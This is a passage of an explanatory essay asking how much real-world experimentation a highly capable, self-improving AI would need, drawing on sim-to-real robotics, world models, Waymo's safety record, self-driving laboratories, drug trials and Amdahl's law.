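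OpenAI used the method for a harder problem, solving a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report that without randomisation, the network that estimated the cube's orientation from camera images was off by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images, which is about as bad as guessing at random. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

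People had previously chosen by hand how widely to vary each setting. OpenAI automated this choice by starting with a single simulated environment and widening the range of a setting whenever the policy coped well at its limits. By the end, the cube weighed anything from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity varied from about 60% to 140% of its normal strength. Akkaya and colleagues first compared the approaches on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 times:

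| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people, two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies scored about the same in simulation, but one did five times as well as the other on the real hand. A laboratory that had only the simulator scores would have picked the wrong one. (Each policy had only ten real trials, so the real averages are rough.)

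Solving a badly scrambled cube took 43 successful moves in a row. With sensors inside the cube that measured how far each face had turned, the best policy managed this in 20% of its ten attempts and completed half of the moves in 60%. With cameras alone, it completed half of the moves in 20% of attempts and never solved the whole cube. Its training took several months and used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

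The policy never practised on the real hand, but the simulator's designers had used measurements from it. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, compared how the joints moved, and corrected the simulator. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes this calibration as the usual first step, which engineers take so that the simulator's random variations will cover the real system.

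The calibration can be quick. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk and run in simulation after modelling its motors from less than four minutes of recorded movement. Two years later, Nikita Rudin and colleagues used a similar motor model and trained the robot to cross rough ground in about 20 minutes on one GPU. Walking suits this method because a robot that can recover from a stumble doesn't need an exact model of the ground.

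### Learning the simulator from recordings

Engineers don't have to write the simulator themselves. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what a camera or another sensor would show next, given what it has shown so far and what the agent does:

(observations so far, action) → next observation

An agent can then practise inside the network's predictions. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling* (2026) explains that this is attractive because real-world trials are slow, some mistakes can't be undone, and a laboratory can run only so many robots in parallel. It also warns that a confidently wrong world model can be worse than none.

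In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested how far such practice can take an agent in the video game Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make progressively better tools, find iron and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

The agent Dreamer 4 trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game itself. It first learned to predict the next frames of the recordings, then to imitate the players and recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions and learned from the successes it predicted there.

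Hafner and colleagues then let Dreamer 4 play 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needed, in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that was built on Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the players made the pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside the world model helped most with the hardest steps, so Dreamer 4 was learning something that imitation had not taught it.

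Seven diamonds in 1,000 games is still a low success rate. The recordings amount to 106 days of continuous play. An earlier version of Dreamer learned by playing the real game, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days at Minecraft's normal speed. The comparison is loose because the earlier agent had simpler controls. Still, the world model doesn't seem to have reduced the total experience needed, and its advantage was that people had already collected that experience.

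Another of their experiments is more encouraging for training robots this way. Most internet video doesn't record which controls anyone pressed. Hafner and colleagues gave the world model all 2,541 hours of video but the players' actions for only 100 of them. By one measure of image quality, it predicted the effects of actions 85% as well as a model given all the actions, and by another it matched that model. A robot might therefore learn most of its physics from internet video and need only a short period of using its own body.

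The world model had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. The model was also imitating a computer game, which follows a fixed program. Far more unexpected things can happen to an agent in a real kitchen or on a real road.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Simulation can also shorten a robot's practice in the real world. In 2018 Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google trained robot arms to pick up objects from 580,000 real attempts, which took seven robots several months. The arms succeeded with 96% of unfamiliar objects. A year later Stephen James and colleagues trained a policy in simulation first. It picked up 70% of unfamiliar objects without any real practice, and 91% after 5,000 real attempts. Simulation replaced about 99% of the real attempts, with a small loss of accuracy.

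More recent robots start with many human demonstrations. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described RECAP, a method in which a robot learns from its own successes and failures and from people who take over when it goes wrong. The underlying model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the number the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures.

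Such gains don't necessarily continue. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Suvir Mirchandani and colleagues in which data from robots' unsupervised practice brought modest gains that soon levelled off and sometimes reversed. A robot may keep practising grasps it already makes well, or wear out its gripper. It may also mistake a failed grasp for a success and learn to repeat it. Luo and colleagues found studies in which robots improved their skills and others in which software improved the way robots learn, but no physical experiment that had isolated a gain due to recursion.

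### The failures nobody put in the simulator

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, argued that a simulated rocket is easier to design than a real one. He thinks someone has to collect real data before anyone can build a realistic simulator, and he lists ways a launch can go wrong. Engineers might forget that fuel sloshing in its tank can push a rocket off course, or someone might order a part that can't stand the heat or leave a step off the pre-launch checklist. A simulator could include any of these problems, but a designer who knew about the problem could avoid it in the real rocket. The dangerous failures are the ones nobody has thought of, so the designer will leave them out of the simulator.

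Lee's main example was Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee accepted that its cars crashed much less often than the average driver. But they struggled with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers, and did not yet carry passengers on freeways without a human driver. He concluded that thousands of lifetimes of simulated practice had not made the software superhuman at driving.

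The company has expanded greatly since then. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone. Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less common.

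An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points the same way. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million Waymo miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars are new and full of sensors while the average human's car may be old, so the comparison partly measures the value of automatic braking. Even with these reservations, Lee's conclusion is out of date for city streets, because Waymo's cars are much better than the average driver at avoiding injuries there.

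His list of weaknesses has held up better. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways, then paused in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. It resumed in July after changing the software. In early November three of its cars again drove into a construction zone, and California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. On November 19 it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs the traffic. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police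 officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

Waymo's simulator has also changed since Lee wrote. In February Waymo (2026) introduced a world model based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. It can produce situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road, and simulate what the cameras and laser sensors would detect. This partly answers Lee, because the designers no longer have to build every hazard themselves. Real data are still involved, though. Genie 3 learned about elephants from a vast collection of videos, and Waymo had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. A reader of Understanding AI also worried that simulators trained on general material might learn from fiction as if it were fact.

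Waymo's recent failures don't quite fit the rocket example, because everyone knows that roads have construction zones. The published scenes from the new simulator include a flooded street, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* mentions an earlier recall over a car that drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Most cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses came after the company had released a fix. Engineers can know about a hazard, and even be able to simulate it, without having covered enough of its forms. They may discover the ones they missed only when the cars are back on the road.

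All of these systems fit Lee's claim that real data must come first, but the amounts of data vary widely. The walking robot's motors needed four minutes of measurements. Waymo's first 20 million miles would have taken 800,000 hours at an average of 25 miles an hour. A self-improving AI could easily spare four minutes for each new skill, but 800,000 hours of driving would keep 1,000 cars on the road day and night for about a month. Even if Lee is right that good simulators require real data, it doesn't follow that building them has to be slow.

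His point about unknown failures also has exceptions. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the Rubik's Cube hand, tied some of its fingers together, and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The training had included none of this, but the hand still managed several turns under each of these conditions. Nobody measured how often it failed. Varied practice can prepare a policy for some problems its designers never listed. It helps that a hand can loosen its grip and try again, whereas a rocket can't try again after a fuel tank bursts.

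One reader who replied to Lee agreed that even a superintelligence would need outside data for its simulators, and thought he and Lee mainly disagreed about how much better than ours those simulators would be. The results with robots suggest the improvement could be large where the physics is familiar and mistakes are recoverable. A system that has to predict people faces additional problems.

### Hidden facts and practice opponents

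Lee asks what an AI would need to find China's best strategy for invading Taiwan. It would have to know how many troops Taiwan has and where they are, what weapons its allies have kept secret, how good morale is, and whether the American public would support a war. An AI can't work these facts out from general principles. Weather forecasters also lack full knowledge of the starting state, but no one deliberately hides it from them. China also can't stage trial invasions to check whether its simulator is right. A police officer at a junction poses a similar problem for simulated driving, because his behaviour depends on what he is thinking.

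Simulated practice can be useful even when some information is hidden. Programs have beaten professional poker players after learning mostly by self-play. Opponents' cards are hidden from a poker program, but the contents of the deck are known, so it can calculate how likely each hand is. In war, by contrast, nobody has a complete list of the weapons an enemy might be hiding, let alone the odds of each.

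Practising against copies of itself also fails to teach an AI the habits of human opponents. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players form and break alliances. Researchers at Meta found that a program trained from scratch by self-play did badly among players with more human habits, because it had developed customs that only its copies shared. Their later program Cicero learned from records of tens of thousands of human games, including the messages players sent each other. In an online league in 2022, it finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero is good evidence that an AI can learn to negotiate with people, but it needed records of human negotiations to do so.

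### Information that does not exist yet

Reed argues that for some questions no such records can exist. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, best known for arguing that prices combine knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no central planner could collect. (Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first.) Reed makes the stronger claim that some of this information doesn't exist until people buy and sell, which is closer to Hayek's later description of competition as a way of discovering things. If so, even a planner who gathered everything people already know would lack it. For example, someone may not know what a new kind of device is worth to her until she has tried it and seen whether her friends use it.

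An experiment from 2006 supports him. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website where more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They randomly assigned some of the visitors to eight groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The songs that listeners liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

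The visitors' tastes were about the same in every group, so even a perfect survey of those tastes beforehand would not have identified the hits. Early downloads were partly a matter of chance, and they influenced what everyone chose later. An AI could still have estimated each song's chances, which may be all that a record company releasing hundreds of songs needs. Reed's argument is stronger when much depends on one outcome, or when a product is so new that earlier sales are little help in predicting how it will sell.

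People may also change their behaviour because of the prediction itself. Suppose 56% of voters would choose a candidate if nobody published a forecast. If a forecast puts her above 50%, some of her supporters stay at home, and she loses half a point for every point above 50 in the forecast. When the published forecast is *p*, her result is

f(*p*) = 56 − 0.5(*p* − 50)

Publishing a forecast of 56% would make it wrong, because she would then get only 53%. A forecast of 54% would be right, since f(54) = 54. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a forecast always exists if the result changes smoothly with the forecast. But to find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly voters react, and the only direct way to measure that is to publish forecasts and see what happens. An enemy who learns of a prediction is even harder to predict, because he will try to make it false.

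### Language models as stand-ins for people

A language model is trained on a great deal of what people write about themselves, so it might serve as a rough simulator of them. The best results so far come from predicting average reactions. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how Americans had responded in 70 survey experiments. In such experiments, researchers typically show people different versions of a message and measure how much each changes their answers. Across 476 of these effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, it was 0.90.

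That is a problem for the strongest version of Reed's claim. The model could not have read any record of the participants' reactions to these messages, but it could predict them fairly well from how people had reacted to other things. It tended to exaggerate the effects, so it was more reliable for choosing between two messages than for estimating how much either would achieve. The participants answered separately and had little reason to mislead anyone, which makes them easier to predict than buyers who copy each other or generals trying to deceive an opponent.

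Simulating a particular person takes more data. In another study from 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a large social survey in each person's place. Its answers matched the person's own 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model did 85% as well as the people themselves. A version given only facts such as age, sex and political views did 71% as well. The interviews helped considerably, but they added about 2,100 hours of new real-world input.

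High accuracy can be misleading here, because people agree about many things. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported on 19 studies comparing people with "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but so were those of models given only basic demographic facts. Across people, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2. The earlier answers raised this correlation, so the twins captured some individual differences, but most of their accuracy came from predicting what people in general would say.

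Models also make people look too much alike. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's imitation of survey respondents with a real American election survey. The average opinions were close, but the simulated opinions varied less. In the simulated data, 48% of the statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those ran in the opposite direction. The same prompts also produced different results three months later. A company that used such data to choose which customers to approach could easily pick the wrong group.

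SimBench, by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues (2025), is a broader test that covers 20 collections of human answers and decisions. A model scores 0 if it does no better than assuming every answer is equally common, and 100 if it reproduces the real distribution exactly. The best model scored about 41. Larger models did better, so newer ones may well have passed that score. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered did not help, as one would expect if it lacked information about the people it was imitating.

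## How many real experiments a very capable AI would need

Most of the simulators that work well rely on real data, from four minutes of motor recordings for a walking robot to five decades of protein structures. An AI trying to invent something very new would probably have to collect some data of its own. Estimates of how much it would need range from almost none to about thirty years' worth.

The thirty-year figure comes from *Contra EY* (Sokolsky, 2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. Sokolsky accepts that engineers can improve on known designs very quickly. They designed and built the Spirit of St. Louis, the plane Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, in 60 days. Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But both projects drew on decades of earlier work. New kinds of technology took much longer. LEDs needed at least 30 years of development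 before they were useful for lighting, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years to go from the first synthesis to mass production. Sokolsky expects a similar delay for an AI, however clever, because people would have to carry out its trial and error.

Most of the years in these histories were not spent on experiments, though. One reader replied that inventors had sometimes dropped an idea for a long time or had to wait for better materials. The Wright brothers, another of Sokolsky's examples, show how much trial and error a good choice of experiment can save. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had expected. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested more than a hundred miniature wings in about two months, and used the results to design a glider that flew well the next year. They still needed hundreds of flights in it to learn how to control an aircraft.

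Ruthenis (2023), in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, argues that practice is valuable only for the information it yields. The best way to act depends only on the goal and the structure of the environment. Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see, without playing a game, that the centre is a good first move. Trial and error is often the easiest way to learn an environment's structure, but a mind that already knew the structure would not need it.

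A critic responded with the example of a pinball table. Nobody can tell from a photograph how worn the bumpers are or where the surface is slightly uneven, so even a superintelligence would play badly at first. But it would not need the thousands of games a person needs, because it could roll the ball across every part of the table, hit each bumper from a few angles and film the results. Ruthenis took this as support for his view, since the AI would be learning from measurements instead of practice. He similarly claimed that engineers could in principle learn enough from small experiments to build a rocket that works the first time, though this would usually cost too much.

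He is probably right about what practice is for, but small experiments also take time. Another commenter noted that he gave no example of a major technology developed without experiments. The pinball critic thought the real disagreement was whether an AI could fit 500 years of research into five weeks or into 50 years.

### Nanotechnology as a dispute about simulation

The same disagreement comes up over advanced nanotechnology, which would involve machines designed and built molecule by molecule. The forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that nobody could develop it without a long research programme. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already measured how every chip on it behaves. Molecular machines have no comparable catalogue of measured parts. Physicists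 know the laws that govern them but can't use those laws to simulate anything so large in full detail.

Yudkowsky replied that people had argued this way in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding, which AlphaFold later largely did. He also thinks that a designer has an easier job than a biologist, since a designer can choose molecules that fold especially predictably. The post's author answered that proteins consist of a few well-understood building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape does not mean knowing what it does. AlphaFold also learned from measured structures, and no comparable collection exists for molecular machines.

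Another commenter suggested that people depend on frequent experiments because they make so many reasoning mistakes. Suppose a design rests on 100 inferences. If each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. If each is right 99.99% of the time, the chance rises to 99%. So a more careful thinker could go much further between experiments. But if one of the steps requires a number that nobody has measured and no one can compute, better reasoning won't supply it.

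Both sides accept that design becomes mostly calculation once the parts are familiar. Chip designers simulate a single transistor in detail, then use a much simpler description of it when they design a circuit. The number of experiments therefore depends on how many parts need measuring and whether they behave differently in combination. Fifty parts that never affect each other would need 50 sets of measurements. Testing every pair as well would add 1,225 tests, and testing every group of three would add another 19,600.

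None of the participants estimated these numbers for a real design. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes the wider debate for the same omission. Many people have asked how capable AI will become, but almost nobody has estimated how long a given number of AIs would need to develop a particular technology. Epoch thinks such estimates can be useful, citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space. He was right, but the first rocket reached space 41 years later, after many others had exploded.

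### Twenty yes-or-no answers

Information theory gives a minimum for an idealised case. Suppose an AI has a million hypotheses, all equally likely, and exactly one is true. A series of *k* yes-or-no results can come out in 2<sup>k</sup> different ways. To tell all the hypotheses apart, the AI needs

2<sup>k</sup> ≥ 1,000,000

and the smallest *k* that satisfies this is 20. To manage with 20, it has to choose tests that each eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses. If it could only check one hypothesis at a time, it would need about 500,000 tests on average.

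Real experiments also give wrong answers. If a result is wrong with probability *p*, it carries at most

1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits of information. For *p* = 0.1 this is 0.53, so the AI needs about 20/0.53, or 38 results, and a few more if it wants to be nearly certain. For *p* = 0.3 it needs about 168.

Prior knowledge shortens the list of hypotheses, but the number of tests falls much more slowly. An AI that could rule out all but a thousand of the million hypotheses by thinking would still need ten results, down from 20. Anissimov imagined a higher intelligence that needs ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. A gap that large is possible only if the lesser one learned very little from most of its experiments, which may well be true of much human research.

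Twenty results don't have to take twenty times as long as one. The AI could number its hypotheses in binary, which takes 20 digits, and ask for every digit at once. In practice, few experiments can answer a question like "Is the seventh digit a 1?" A more realistic problem is to find the temperature at which an alloy starts to crack, given a million possible settings. Each test shows only whether the alloy cracks at one temperature. With *m* furnaces, the AI can divide the remaining range into *m* + 1 parts in each round:

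| Furnaces | Rounds | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

With more equipment, an AI can get the answer sooner, although it wastes most of the tests. A well-funded AI that needs an answer quickly might run far more experiments than a human scientist would.

Some experiments have to wait no matter how many machines there are. Nobody can test a material before it exists, or look at a cell through a new microscope before it is built. An experimenter may also get a result that none of the hypotheses predicted, and then has to think of new ones before choosing the next test. How much these delays matter depends on how long each round of experiments takes. A commenter quoted by Sokolsky says a finished chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make. At that rate, 20 successive designs would take about five to nine years, while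 20 rounds of a one-day chemical test would take less than three weeks.

### How well programs choose experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the program picks an experiment, translates it into instructions for the machines, collects the data, updates its model and starts again. Researchers can use these laboratories to measure how many fewer experiments they need when the experiments are chosen well.

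*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of this kind. The median program needed a sixth as many experiments as the comparison method to reach its target. The savings ranged from a factor of 1.3 to 100 and tended to be larger when more settings had to be adjusted together.

Most comparisons were with choosing experiments at random, which no competent scientist does. Fewer were with people, and those results were closer. In a simulated search for the best temperature to make a material, the program needed ten trials and human experts needed 13 or 14. In a larger contest with ten variables, 50 expert chemists got 15% higher yields than the program in the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the program had overtaken their average. It also found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

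The program probably began badly because it knew no chemistry, while the chemists had years of experience. An AI that had read the literature and kept perfect track of its results might do better than either. Still, a factor of six is far below the factor of 100 that Anissimov imagined. Adesiji and colleagues also found in simulations that random measurement errors can greatly increase the number of experiments needed when the best conditions are hard to find.

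Automation can also make a search less efficient. *AutoSciLab* (2024) used about 500 experiments to work out how the height an object reaches depends on its starting speed. An ordinary grid of starting conditions would have needed about ten.

### Screening a million candidates

An AI can also reduce the number of laboratory tests by simulating the candidates first. Suppose that 100 of a million possible materials are good. Random testing would find one good material per 10,000 tests on average. If a simulator passes 90% of the good materials and 1% of the bad ones, 90 good and 9,999 bad materials remain, and the laboratory will find a good one about every 112 tests.

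| Good materials that pass | Bad materials that pass | Number left to test | Tests per good material |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | No simulator | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,090 | 12 |
| 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 112 |
| 90% | 10% | 100,080 | 1,112 |
| 50% | 10% | 100,040 | 2,001 |
| 50% | 50% | 500,000 | 10,000 |

The number of real experiments needed depends almost entirely on the ratio of the first two columns, which was also the deciding factor for models that mark their own answers. If the simulator passes good and bad materials equally often, it saves no experiments. When good materials are rare, it has to reject nearly all the bad ones to be of much use.

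If a second simulator had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 81 good materials and about 100 bad ones would pass both, and the laboratory would need only about two tests for each success. But a second simulator that had learned from the first might pass the same bad materials and add almost nothing.

CHIP.pl's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026) describes a real search of this type. Machine learning picked out promising compounds, researchers checked them with slower calculations based on quantum physics, and a team at Rice University then made samples in the laboratory. Two were new superconductors, which is some evidence that the method works, but both superconduct only below 1 kelvin, so they have no obvious practical use.

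Simulators can also leave out a requirement, such as whether a material can be made. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* had seven AI models look for new materials that could help cool stacked computer chips. Each model averaged between 1.3 and 4 per run that passed the computational tests. Only one material, found by GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible recipe for making it. According to MIT's *Making materials* (2026), researchers already have enormous libraries of theoretical materials, and working out how to make them takes slow trial and error. MIT researchers have built a model that suggests recipes, which could remove some of this work.

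### Laboratories run partly by AI

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) is the most detailed record of an AI running real experiments. The experiments were on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell extract, without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures, robots at Ginkgo Bioworks tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made a standard protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

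Thousands of mixtures could be tested side by side, but the rounds had to follow one another. Each mixture had to incubate for about 20 hours, so the six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation if all the mixtures in a round had incubated at once. Most of the remaining months went to slower work around the experiments. People did some of this work, ordering new chemicals, preparing and loading supplies, and improving the cell extract. Very little of the delay came from the biology, so better robots and faster deliveries could have saved a great deal of time.

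Some of the work reduced the noise. At first, repeated tests of the same mixture often differed by more than 40% of their average. The team changed several of the stock solutions, and the typical figure fell to 17%. The number of repeats needed for a given precision grows with the square of the noise, so this change cut that number by about four-fifths.

It is harder to say how much GPT-5's judgement contributed. Before it had seen the paper that set the previous record, it suggested several ingredients that had made that record possible. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the model got the paper, internet access and tools for analysing data, but people had also just improved the extract and the DNA. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that once the model had the paper and tools, it needed three rounds and two months to beat the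 record. It also notes that the result covers one protein and one production system.

A later project in chemistry needed fewer rounds. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes how GPT-5.4 chose a reaction that drug chemists find unreliable and proposed an additive to improve it. An automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. The model's initial proposals were good enough to need only one round of corrections. Chemists gave final approval for the experiments and later repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, 11 of which gave higher yields than before.

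A fast laboratory can also produce wrong results quickly. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes and tests inorganic powders around the clock. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that it completes cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, although a jammed rack can still stop it until a student logs in to fix it. Chemistry World describes its best-known run, in 2023, when it performed 21 experiments a day for 17 days. Its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, but outside chemists examined the data and concluded that none of them was new.

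Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged the concerns in *Author Correction*. People re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand. The correction confirms 36 of 40 successes, leaves four undecided, and explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction system. A-Lab had therefore done most of the chemistry correctly, but it took more than two years to settle what 17 days of experiments had produced.

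Several companies are now building laboratories of this kind. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*, reports that Radical AI can make and test more than 25 alloys a day, and names Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs as competitors. Periodic's co-founder Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, gave his reasons in an interview reported in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). He thinks that a superintelligence with all human knowledge but no laboratory could form hypotheses and run simulations, but after that it could only keep thinking. Published data on materials are noisy, papers leave out important details, and scientists rarely publish failures.

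Fedus has a laboratory to promote, but one of his observations goes against his own argument. Soon after Periodic opened a small laboratory, its scientists had more data than they could understand, so for a while they were short of analysis rather than experiments. Periodic then trained a model called Neon on the laboratory's results to interpret X-ray patterns, the task that had given A-Lab so much trouble.

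### Drugs and patients

Drug development has a short computational stage, followed by long trials in people. To treat the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target and a molecule to block it. It reached a candidate drug, rentosertib, in about 18 months, after making fewer than 80 molecules. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 less. This is promising, but the trial was small, and its results came about three years after the first volunteer took the drug.

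In a 2024 review, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, only four of ten had succeeded, about the average rate. Though the numbers are small, they are consistent with the idea that AI had become good at designing molecules but not yet much better at predicting which ones would cure people.

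The size of a trial depends heavily on how well the drug works. If the drug improves patients' results by δ and individual results vary with standard deviation σ, each of two groups needs roughly

n ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

patients for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A drug whose effect is as large as σ needs 16 patients in each group, and one with a tenth of that effect needs 1,600. An AI that invented much better drugs could therefore test them on far fewer people. It could recruit them sooner, but it would still have to wait for the treatment to take effect and for any slow side effects to appear.

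### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tries to estimate the overall speed-up. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratories. He lists five things that would limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
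- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and others have so many interacting parts that it is hard to isolate the effect of one.
- **People.** Laws, habits and ethical limits slow down trials and the adoption of new treatments.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs some minimum amount of energy.

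Amodei guesses biology would still go at least ten times faster, with 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. His main reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half the progress. These are mostly tools such as gene editing and better microscopes, and he thinks many of them could have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene editor. Most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so many AIs could work on them at the same time.

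The CRISPR case suggests that more thinking would have helped. But a list of famous successes leaves out the ideas that looked just as promising and failed in the laboratory, so it understates how common promising ideas are and how much of an obstacle experiments are.

Dario Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. He expects developing a drug that works very well to take about a year, and thinks researchers may need a few attempts to find one. One year therefore allows only a single attempt, while five to ten years allow several in a row. Some readers found this too cautious. One commenter on the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be sure there was no way round these delays, when AIs would be putting far more thought into them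 than our whole civilisation ever has.

Amodei partly agrees, since he expects AI to find ways round many of the limits over time. His example for ageing is a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that would show within months whether a treatment was slowing ageing. Researchers could look for one in existing medical records. But a marker that predicts health in untreated people can mislead once a drug changes it directly. People with more "good" cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised it by about 72%. In 2006 the company stopped a trial with 15,000 patients because more people were dying among those taking the drug than among those who weren't.

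## How real-world steps change the speed of self-improvement

An AI might design a drug in an afternoon and still have to wait years for the results of the trial. Computer engineers met the same problem decades ago, when they added processors to a machine and found that they couldn't divide every step of a program among them. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of the whole job:

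S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part now goes. Suppose thinking took 90% of the time in a research project. Thinking ten times faster makes the project 5.3 times faster, and thinking a thousand times faster makes it 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking makes it only ten times faster, because the other steps still take a tenth of the original time. Ten years of progress can fit into a week only if the steps that don't speed up took no more than about 0.2% of the original time.

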